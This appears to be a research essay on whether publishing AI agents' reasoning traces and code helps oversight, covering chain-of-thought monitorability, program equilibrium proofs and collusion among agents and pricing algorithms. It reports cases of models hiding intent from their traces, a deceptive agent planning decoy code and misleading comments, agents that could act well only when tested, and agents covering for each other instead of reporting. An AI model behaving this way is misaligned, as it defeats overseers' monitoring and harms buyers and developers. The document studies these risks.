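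Developers can also apply this pressure by mistake. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Anthropic did so in about 8% of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The post argues that this significantly reduces confidence that the model's traces would reveal an intention to misbehave. Rewarding only presentable answers may have a similar effect. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so presentable reasoning makes a presentable answer more likely, and training can reinforce both.

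The damage may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that concentrates on a model's least informative traces. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor checks for. The method substantially restored the usefulness of traces in models the researchers had deliberately degraded, including some trained under direct pressure from a monitor.

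There is also some evidence that models are not very good at controlling what they write in their reasoning traces. OpenAI measured this ability and found that larger models did somewhat better, but that control declined as models thought for longer. In one small model, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, cut the score by more than a factor of ten. These results make it less likely that models deliberately write their traces for an audience, though training could still have shaped the traces without such control.

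These experiments all concern training, and none measures the effect of publishing traces by itself. A developer that published traces but never trained on them, or on readers' reactions to them, would avoid most of this problem. But outsiders would have to trust that it had kept to this, and the Anthropic case suggests that a developer can intend to and still fail.

### When showing the reasoning makes decisions worse

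Publishing an agent's reasoning requires the agent to reason in text, and agents that do so may perform worse at some jobs. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run with or without visible reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights speaking and staying silent equally, a version trained to decide directly scored 0.620, and the version that reasoned first scored 0.536.

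The gap was largest for missed opportunities. The direct version stayed silent at 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, and the reasoning version at 57.9%. The reported rates imply that only 38 of the 400 test moments called for speech, so the two versions missed 3 and 22. But the direct version spoke out of turn more often, about 100 times compared with 84, so the two made almost the same number of mistakes overall, 103 and 106. The reasoning version is clearly worse for an assistant that should warn a doctor about a dangerous prescription, but the choice is less obvious for one that sits in on meetings.

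These results do not show that reasoning made the model worse in general. Before extra training, the model without reasoning spoke at nearly every opportunity and scored 0.096. Training made the version without reasoning good, but the same trained model scored only 0.367 when it had to reason. Mendi and Bent also tried reinforcement learning on the reasoning version, which then scored 0.520 and 0.549. These scores differed from the original by no more than repeated training runs differed from one another. The conversations were synthetic and the model was small, so a stronger model might not face this trade-off.

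Their study also shows how a test can exaggerate faithfulness. When they cut the reasoning short, many decisions changed, which would usually count as evidence that the decisions depended on it. But replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content did have a modest influence.

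The researchers then added a reward for reasoning that affected the decision. After training, the reasons stated in the traces matched the correct type of intervention 47.4% of the time, up from 37.8%, but the tests of faithfulness showed no measurable improvement. Someone reading this model's published traces would see better explanations and might wrongly conclude that they were more faithful.

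### What an imperfect trace is good for

Traces are useful for catching what an agent leaves out of its messages. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the final answers from his cue experiment separately for words related to the cue. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the cue, only the trace contained such words. In 0.5%, only the answer did, and in 11.8% neither did. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a cue, but 93% of its traces did. A trace can contain a cue-related word without stating that the cue influenced the answer, so these figures overstate how often traces disclose that influence. Even so, an auditor who reads only the agents' messages to each other will miss a lot that their traces contain.

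A trace that states a plan to cheat is therefore a good reason to investigate, even if traces often omit such plans. A trace with no such plan is much less reliable as evidence that the agent is safe, especially if the model's developer may have trained on its reasoning.

Traces can also help developers find mistakes. When playing against tit-for-tat, the DeepSeek model often ended a round with the wrong idea of its opponent, and in 94.6% of those rounds it had held the right idea earlier in the trace. A developer can find where the model abandoned the right idea, then delete or change the sentences around that point to test whether they caused the change.

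The same approach works for motives. If the Hugging Face agents attacked because they were mistaken about the scorer, the attacks should stop in a contained rerun that explains the scoring. If two selling agents keep bicycle prices high, an auditor should not clear them just because neither trace mentions an agreement. A better test would be to hide each seller's messages from the other and see whether prices fall.

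## Can agents cooperate by reading each other's decision rules?

Unlike a reasoning trace, a program's code cannot leave out what produced a decision, because running the code produces it. If two agents can read each other's code and know that this code will be run, each can work out what the other will do without relying on what the other says it will do. Theorists have shown that this can make cooperation stable between self-interested agents that meet only once, which is probably the strongest theoretical argument for disclosure.

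### The program game

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines the game that makes this precise. It starts from John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The exchange that follows the bicycle sale is an example of an ordinary game. Each side gets 2 if both deal honestly and 0 if both cheat. If only one side cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1.

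In the program game, the owners do not choose between honesty and cheating themselves. Each submits a program, which receives the text of the other program as input and outputs an action. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two programs, and U₁(p₁, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) for the payoffs from the actions they output. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if

U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₂(p₁, q) for every program q.

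This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Unlike in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to cheating changes the text that the other program reads, which may change what that program does.

The simplest program that uses this compares its opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and trace the idea to work by economists in the 1980s. If both owners submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each owner gets 2. If the seller's owner submits any other program, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so the buyer's CliqueBot defects and the seller gets at most 0. The buyer is in the same position, so neither gains by switching.

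This test compares the programs' text rather than their behavior. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two CliqueBots that defect against each other because they differ by one comment, a note to human readers that has no effect when the program runs. Two companies' programs would also defect against each other if the companies had independently written the same program in different languages. An owner could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

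Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the bicycle exchange, this is 0 for both sides, since an agent facing a cheat can always cheat too. In the equilibrium, the programs prescribe the strategies and punish any player who submits a different text.

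But readable rules can hold a lopsided deal in place just as firmly as a fair one. Suppose both programs have the buyer always pay and the seller ship a sound bike only 40% of the time. The seller then averages 2.6 and the buyer 0.2. If the buyer's owner submits any other program, the seller's program always cheats and the buyer gets 0 at best, so the buyer's owner accepts the deal. Barasz and colleagues point out a related gap in their own approach, which can turn a game with several good outcomes into a bargaining problem but does not resolve it. Reading each other's code might get the bicycle agents to deal honestly once they have a price, but it would not determine what the price should be.

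### Cooperation by proof

A program that checked its opponent's behaviour instead of its text would be less brittle. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads its opponent's code and searches for a formal proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. Barasz and colleagues had earlier studied FairBot, a version with no limit on proof length. The proofs are in a system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs. As long as that system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate too.

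DupocBot's behavior against simple opponents is easy to work out. If the opponent always defects, no proof of cooperation exists, so DupocBot defects. If the opponent always cooperates, DupocBot finds a fairly short proof of this and cooperates.

If both owners submit DupocBot and k is large enough, both copies cooperate. This outcome is much less obvious, because the seller's copy cooperates only if it can prove that the buyer's copy will, which depends on what the buyer's copy can prove about the seller's, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, roughly 95% guessed, after about five minutes of discussion, that the proof searches would find nothing and both copies would defect.

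Two DupocBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. If C has a short enough proof, then C is true, because each copy would find the proof and cooperate. Löb showed that whenever a proof system of this kind can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C. The system cannot prove that conditional for most statements, but it can for this one because the programs' own instructions make it true.

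Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Call it S, and let it read "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences like this. Leaving aside the lengths of the proofs, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S has one. Combining this with what S says gives a proof that both programs cooperate. So if S has a proof, C has a proof.
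2. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate.
3. It follows that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S says, so steps 1 and 2 have just proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, step 3 implies that both programs cooperate. All of this is a finite argument that the system can write down, so it is a proof of C, and both programs find it.

The argument relies only on the programs' instruction to cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation, and does not assume that they cooperate. The same reasoning cannot show that they defect, because they have no matching instruction to defect when they find a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that tracks proof length, which guarantees that the proof fits within k characters once k is large enough.

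Barasz and colleagues extend the argument to programs that are not exact copies. Let A be the statement that the seller's program cooperates, and B the statement that the buyer's does. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so a proof of A makes B true and a proof of B makes A true. A proof of "A and B" therefore makes both true, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Added comments, a different programming language, and even some differences in the axioms do not prevent cooperation.

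Two DupocBots also form a program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program can get a payoff of 3 only if that program defects while DupocBot cooperates, which never happens.

A practical objection is that searching for a proof takes too long. The simplest search tries every possible string in alphabetical order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so programs could try the proof of their own cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. They are right, but this works best when the developers have prepared for each other's designs, and a ready-made proof helps less as the designs differ more.

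### Running the other program

The other way to find out what an opponent will do is to run its program. If two programs simply simulate each other, the process never ends, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. If the probability is 5%, it takes about 20 runs on average before one of two such programs cooperates without simulating the other. Each earlier run then copies that cooperation, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

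Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with a simulation in place of the previous round. The drawback is that a program that always defects can exploit it 5% of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation has an advantage over CliqueBot because it treats two programs that act the same in the same way, even if their code looks different. Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computing than searching for proofs, but Critch and colleagues think a well-directed proof search could be faster.

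### The cost of cooperating by default

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", instead searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. It is nicer in one respect, because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. But two CupodBots with a large k defect against each other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem now implies defection instead of cooperation.

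The outcome when DupocBot meets CupodBot was an open problem until November 2026. Critch and colleagues guessed that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but the natural argument from symmetry had a gap. Duclaux and colleagues closed it by building a proof system in which swapping the symbols for cooperating and defecting throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

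The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa. Applied to a match between them, it makes the programs trade places and reverses both actions. The result is still a match between one DupocBot and one CupodBot, so each program must act as it did before. That is possible only if the two programs take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1, however large k is. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

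CupodBot loses to DupocBot even though it can read all of DupocBot's code. Neither program finds the proof it searches for, so CupodBot cooperates by default and DupocBot defects by default. CupodBot is exploitable because its default is public. An owner who has read its code knows that any program whose defection is too hard to prove will earn 3 against it instead of 2. DupocBot is one such program, and deliberately tangled code that defects would do just as well. Tangled code gains nothing against DupocBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate.

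Critch and colleagues conclude from this that institutions and software about to reveal their inner workings should first switch from cooperating by default to requiring evidence before they cooperate. In the bicycle sale, a buyer that publishes the rule "pay unless the seller is provably dishonest" invites sellers who are hard to investigate. The rule "pay if the seller is provably honest" gives sellers a reason to be open.

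A program that always cooperates is even easier to exploit, but DupocBot cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With no limit on proof length, it cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with limited proof length. Whether that version cooperates with its own copy depends on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof has failed.

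Readable code also lets opponents respond to features unrelated to honesty. Duclaux and colleagues include a program that defects against CupodBot and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues point out that no program does best against every other program, because someone can always write an opponent like this.

### Which programs survive?

Duclaux and colleagues studied which of eight programs owners would choose if every program could read the others' code in full. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs. The remaining four test the opponent's code by running it against other programs. TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. OBot cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. DBot defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, so it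 defects against CooperateBot. EBot combines several checks.

The researchers worked out the result of every pairing, allowed owners to choose at random among programs, and found three groups of equilibria. In the first, both sides always cooperate and get 2. In the second, the owners mix CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, both sides cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches, and each averages 1.5. In the third, both sides always defect and get 0, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so full transparency makes cooperation possible but does not rule out mutual defection.

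In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both owners choose DupocBot at least one time in nine. If one chose it less often, the other could gain by switching to a program that cheats CooperateBot or TitForTatBot. Suppose an owner's opponent chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t, and DupocBot the rest of the time. These three programs all cooperate with one another, so the owner can get 2 by choosing any of them. DefectBot would get 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the others, an average of 3c, so c can be at most 2/3. OBot would get 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot, so 2c + 3t can be at most 2. The largest total for c and t that meets both conditions is 8/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot.

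The researchers simulated populations of programs to see which equilibrium each would reach. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. Some ended with only DupocBot, but most ended with a mix of DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

The result holds up fairly well when the assumptions change. With ten programs in the library, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Two of the pairings among the original eight depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths, and if the assumed answer is wrong, the figure is 95.9%. But the simulations leave out random changes in the programs' shares. The three surviving programs earn the same against one another, so selection doesn't maintain DupocBot's share. In a real population, that share could drift below one in nine, and then DefectBot or OBot would start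 to spread. The results also assume that every program can read every other in full. When programs have less information, cooperation appears only above a certain level of transparency.

Cooperation among the players is not always good for everyone else, either. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who publicly promise to match any competitor's price, which can make charging the monopoly price the best choice for all of them.

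### What language models do with readable programs

People wrote all the programs described so far. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs.

The reading test used 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. Models had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and the names of the strategies. It was still right 84.2% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string, so its predictions relied mostly on the code's logic and not just on recognising famous strategies. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

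These are 2025 models, and newer ones should do better. But the test is also easier than DupocBot's problem, because the opponent in the test always does the same thing, while a real opponent may be reading the program too.

For the writing test, agents running on Kimi-K2 played in pairs. Before each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's program from the previous stage and the results so far. It wrote a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a Python program. The program played ten rounds and could read the opponent's current code while running. The researchers gave the agents one of three goals. Some had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, though they could defend themselves. The rest were told that they could mislead their opponents, including through how they wrote their code.

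The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. The researchers ran each pairing ten times and had GPT-4o label what each program was written to do.

The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' earlier programs and sometimes copied parts of them. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to write feints, programs designed mainly to mislead, with any frequency. Both the deceptive agents and those that maximised their own score took some points from cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents overall.

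One deceptive agent in the coin game noticed that its opponent's last program followed a fixed rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. Its written plan called for hiding this with a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, harmless-sounding names for the parts that made the prediction, and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

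The finished program has neither the decoy nor the comment (the coding instructions forbade comments), and the prediction is plainly visible in a short loop at the end. A careful reader could see that the program predicts its opponent, but not that the agent had set out to deceive. Only the plan showed that intent, and the opponent never saw the plan. So there can be a reason to publish an agent's reasoning even when its decision rule is public.

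Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated what would happen if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without access to the opponent's code. A comparison with agents that could not see each other's programs would have helped isolate the effect of reading code.

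A smaller experiment more directly addresses CliqueBot's limitation, which is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, using simple tools such as keyword searches. Two copies of the model wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Once both had cooperated in a round, they did so again in 305 out of 306 cases. So cooperation does not require identical text. However, the prompt also suggested cooperating at the start and falling back on tit-for-tat, and that alone could explain much of the result.

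### From short programs to neural networks

DupocBot can cooperate only with a program that it can prove something about, and nobody knows how to extract a rule short enough for a proof from a language model's weights. DupocBot would find no proof about an agent built on such a model within any realistic limit, so it would defect even if the agent were honest. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their programs and large neural networks, and hope that research on what happens inside the networks will help close it.

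Critch and colleagues are more optimistic about extending their results. They argue that the results should hold for any reasoner that can express statements about programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. Nor does an agent need to be certain that its opponent will cooperate. They describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. Two copies with q = 0.9 both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But this version still needs a proof about its opponent. A language model may be able to follow Löb's argument but have no way to apply it to another model's weights.

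Simulation seems more promising, since an owner could rehearse against a copy of the other side's agent. But a rehearsal shows only how the agent behaves in the cases the owner tries. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, testing discourages cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real interaction. A selling agent that recognises rehearsals could ship a sound bike in every rehearsal and a broken one in the actual sale. DupocBot's proof does not have this weakness, since it covers the actual match the two programs are playing.

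Each side must also be sure that the published agent is the one it is dealing with. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial features of their setup. Verifying a language-model agent is even harder, because changing one line of its private instructions can change its behavior without changing the published weights.

For now, it may be more realistic to let language models write short programs and have those programs make the binding decisions. The two bicycle agents could negotiate however they liked, then each submit a few lines of code to a service that both owners trust to run it. They would need to disclose only those lines and could keep their price limits and reasoning private. The buyer's program could commit to releasing the money if the seller's program commits to handing over the bike. But the seller's program can commit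 only to things that software controls, such as releasing a shipping label, so it cannot guarantee that the brakes work.

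## When does knowing about one another lead agents to collude?

If a buyer and a seller submit programs that commit them to deal honestly, both gain and nobody else loses. Two sellers could use the same kind of programs to commit to high prices. Suppose each has a similar bike and can either ask $75 or undercut the other at $60. The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where holding at $75 is cooperating and undercutting is defecting. Both do better if neither undercuts, but each is tempted to. Whatever helps a buyer and a seller trust each other will also help two sellers trust each other, but when sellers cooperate to keep prices high, buyers lose, and the sellers' payoffs don't include those losses.

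The same problem arises in the case that worries Duclaux and colleagues, where agents that should check each other's work cover for each other instead. With the payoffs from the bicycle exchange, an agent gets 3 if it reports a partner that covers for it, and −1 if it covers for a partner that reports it. If both cover, each gets 2 and the developers learn nothing, so the developers want both agents to defect by reporting each other.

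### How much do the agents need to know?

Mutual cooperation can be stable when programs can read each other's full code, but both sides defect when they have no information about each other. To study the range in between, Duclaux and colleagues replace the opponent's code with a belief about the opponent, which assigns a probability to each of the eight programs in their library. A designer controls how precise that belief is.

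DupocBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose it is given a probability of 0.6 that its opponent is another DupocBot, 0.25 that it is TitForTatBot and 0.15 that it is DefectBot. It runs its usual test on each candidate, finds that it would cooperate with the first two, and adds their probabilities to get 0.85. It then compares this total with its caution level, cooperating if the level is 0.8 and defecting if it is 0.9.

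Transparency, written t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. If the signal leaves H bits on average, then

t = 1 − H/3.

At t = 0 the signal is useless, and at t = 1 it identifies the opponent exactly.

The researchers tried two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals don't clearly distinguish programs that act alike. For example, DupocBot and OBot act differently against only two of the eight programs, so they are easy to confuse when the behavioural signal is vague. Code signals don't clearly distinguish programs whose source code has a similar structure.

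With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, the agents shift abruptly from defection to cooperation as t rises. At t = 0.47, mutual defection is the only stable outcome. At t = 0.48, full cooperation is stable too, and all the simulated populations end up there. The signal at t = 0.48 still leaves about 1.56 bits of uncertainty, roughly as much as a choice among three equally likely programs. So these agents can start to collude well before they know exactly which program they face.

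The lowest transparency at which full cooperation appeared was as follows:

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and those that demand certainty need full transparency. Code signals produce cooperation at lower transparency than the other kind of signal among less cautious programs, but at higher transparency among more cautious ones, so neither kind is always safer. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, although no simulated population ended there once transparency reached the threshold. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and both sides cooperated in about a fifth of matches.

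Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if each owner can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the stable outcomes in which owners do not randomise are the same as in the ordinary game. This is because the opponent cannot make its response depend on whether the program cheats, however much else the signal reveals. An agent might know its partner's developer, size and training data, but if it cannot tell from these whether the partner will report it, the two have no basis for a deal. Developers who worry about collusion should therefore pay particular attention to information that would reveal a betrayal.

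The exact thresholds are of little use for predicting how real agents behave, because they are based on eight toy programs with one set of payoffs and on the assumption that all eight are equally likely before the signal arrives. They also depend on one answer to the unsolved question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. A designer could then not prevent collusion just by keeping transparency below a single threshold.

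### What language models do when told they are alike

Language models vary how cautious they are, and many respond similarly to information about their opponent. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. They then gave each model a score from 0 to 100% for how similar it was to the other player. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

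The models' reasoning traces suggest that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. The traces included the model's own payoff in every setting but rarely the total for both players. As the score rose, the argument that a similar agent would probably make the same choice became more common. To apply this argument to the bicycle payoffs, let b be the probability that the other agent would switch along with you. If you switch from honesty to cheating, you get 0 with probability b and 3 otherwise, an average of 3(1 − b). Honesty gets you 2, so cheating gets you more on average only if b is below one third. The cutoff is one half in the version of the game that Kundu and colleagues used.

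Philosophers disagree about this argument. One objection is that your choice does not cause the other agent's choice, so you do better by defecting whatever the other agent does. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way, and it defected even at a score of 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior was harder to explain, because it cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

The similarity score influenced agents even when it was meaningless. When told the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded it, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, at a score of 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. If agents this easily influenced were checking each other's work, a false claim of similarity might lead them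 to cover for each other.

Kundu and colleagues also let the models judge similarity, which bears more directly on publishing reasoning. Each model saw another model's answers to test questions, its reasoning, or both, but not its own answers, and rated how similar they were to each other. The ratings were generally high, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which the models' answers often differed. The models defected on each other almost every time when the researchers computed similarity on that test from actual agreement between answers. They recovered about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating when they had instead read each other's answers and reasoning.

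Reasoning did not always raise cooperation more than answers did, but on a personality test, ratings based on reasoning alone recovered 80% of the possible gain in cooperation, compared with 40% for ratings based on answers alone. Perhaps models find one another's reasoning familiar even when it leads to different conclusions. If so, publishing reasoning could encourage agents to cooperate, or collude, by making them seem more alike than they are.

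In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into groups that had to reach a joint decision. In one game, at least three quarters of the votes had to go to a single leader. In another, the agents repeatedly had to agree on a member to remove. Telling the agents which family each belonged to lowered the success rate from 96% to 81% and increased the text they generated by 55%. Agents tended to adopt the votes of peers with the same label, and the groups split into factions in all 24 experiments with family labels and in none of the 12 without. Shuffled labels and colour labels also produced factions, which followed the labels rather than the underlying models.

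The two experiments differ in ways that probably explain the conflict:

- **Incentives.** Each of Kundu's players gained by cheating, so the problem was to resist temptation. Del Giudice's agents had a shared goal and no reason to cheat, so the problem was to agree.
- **Numbers.** Kundu's main game had two players, and similarity could only bring them together. In a mixed group of nine or more, a label also marks most of the others as different. Kundu and colleagues themselves found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players.
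- **Information.** Kundu's players received a score that was supposed to describe how they make decisions. A family name or a colour carries no direct information about that.

In both experiments, agents cooperated more readily with those they were told were like them. That could be a problem in a market where most sellers use the same model, because those sellers could cooperate at everyone else's expense, much like a cartel. But neither experiment included a third party that could lose from the agents' cooperation, so evidence of actual harm has to come from prices.

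### Concrete prices in Denmark

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that collusion to keep prices high tends to break down when firms cannot see what their rivals actually charge, because each can win customers with secret discounts. A secret discount is the kind of invisible change in behaviour that makes cooperation impossible in the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues.

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes the Danish market for ready-mixed concrete, where manufacturers posted official prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25% to 31%. In 1993 the Danish antitrust authority decided to make the actual prices public, because it thought buyers would find better deals if they knew what others paid. It collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions and published each plant's prices, usually about three months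 late. Within a year, average prices had risen by 15 to 20%, while general inflation was 1 to 2%. Around the city of Aarhus, different firms' prices also converged.

Albaek and colleagues consider several other explanations for the price increase. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. Plants had plenty of spare capacity. Even in 1987, when production was over 50% higher than in 1994, they used only about 41% of their total capacity. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement became cheaper. The regional pattern also fits their view that publication helped the firms coordinate. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the plants in the published figures supplied nearly the whole local market. They rose much less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants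 were too far apart to compete much.

This is fairly strong evidence for a single case. Its main weakness is that the price series starts in January 1994, so it shows almost nothing about how prices moved before publication. Some of the rise may also have been a recovery from recession prices. The authority stopped publishing in 1996. It acknowledged that official and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had gone up.

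### When rivals can read the pricing rule

The Danish firms saw each other's past prices. A firm that knows a rival's pricing rule also knows how the rival would respond to prices the firm has not yet tried. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) models firms that commit to a pricing algorithm for a time. Competitors eventually learn the algorithm and can revise their own in response. He concludes that, within certain parameter ranges, such algorithms "not only facilitate collusion but inevitably lead to it".

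Lamba and Zhuk's *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (2026) shows how in a simpler version, where two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. Per customer, each seller earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

1. Seller A's algorithm always charges the low price. The most that seller B can earn for now is 1. B chooses an algorithm that matches A's price, which still earns it 1.
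2. A learns B's algorithm and gets a chance to revise its own. It can no longer undercut B, because B will match any cut. A low price would earn A 1, and a high price 2, so A moves to the high price. It also adopts a matching algorithm, since B could undercut one that always charged the high price.
3. Both now charge the high price, and neither gains by changing its algorithm.

The sellers never exchange a message or make an agreement. This is close to how program equilibrium works, with customers paying for the cooperation.

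Lamba and Zhuk point out that Salcedo's result holds only when firms almost never revise their algorithms. How much a firm cares about its rival's next move depends on how soon that move will come. With a discount rate of 5% a year, a firm would give equal weight to profits before and after the next revision only if revisions came about once in 20 years. If firms revise five times a year, a wide range of outcomes becomes possible, including competition. However, Lamba and Zhuk consider many of those equilibria unrealistic because they need very complicated strategies. Their conclusion that at least one seller eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit depends on the reasonable assumption that each seller responds only to its rival's current algorithm.

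In this model, keeping algorithms secret would not help customers much. Each algorithm is a list of replies to the prices a rival might charge, so the effort needed to learn it grows only in proportion to the number of possible prices. A language-model agent's rule is far more complicated, so a rival could learn a lot from the agent's published instructions or reasoning that would be hard to learn from watching prices.

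### Prices set by language models

Agents can reach high prices without reading any rules. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a simulation in which two copies of a simple algorithm learned by trial and error to answer a price cut with a much larger one. The threat of a price war kept both prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such algorithms often need long training, which makes them harder to use in practice. Language models can instead start from a short written instruction.

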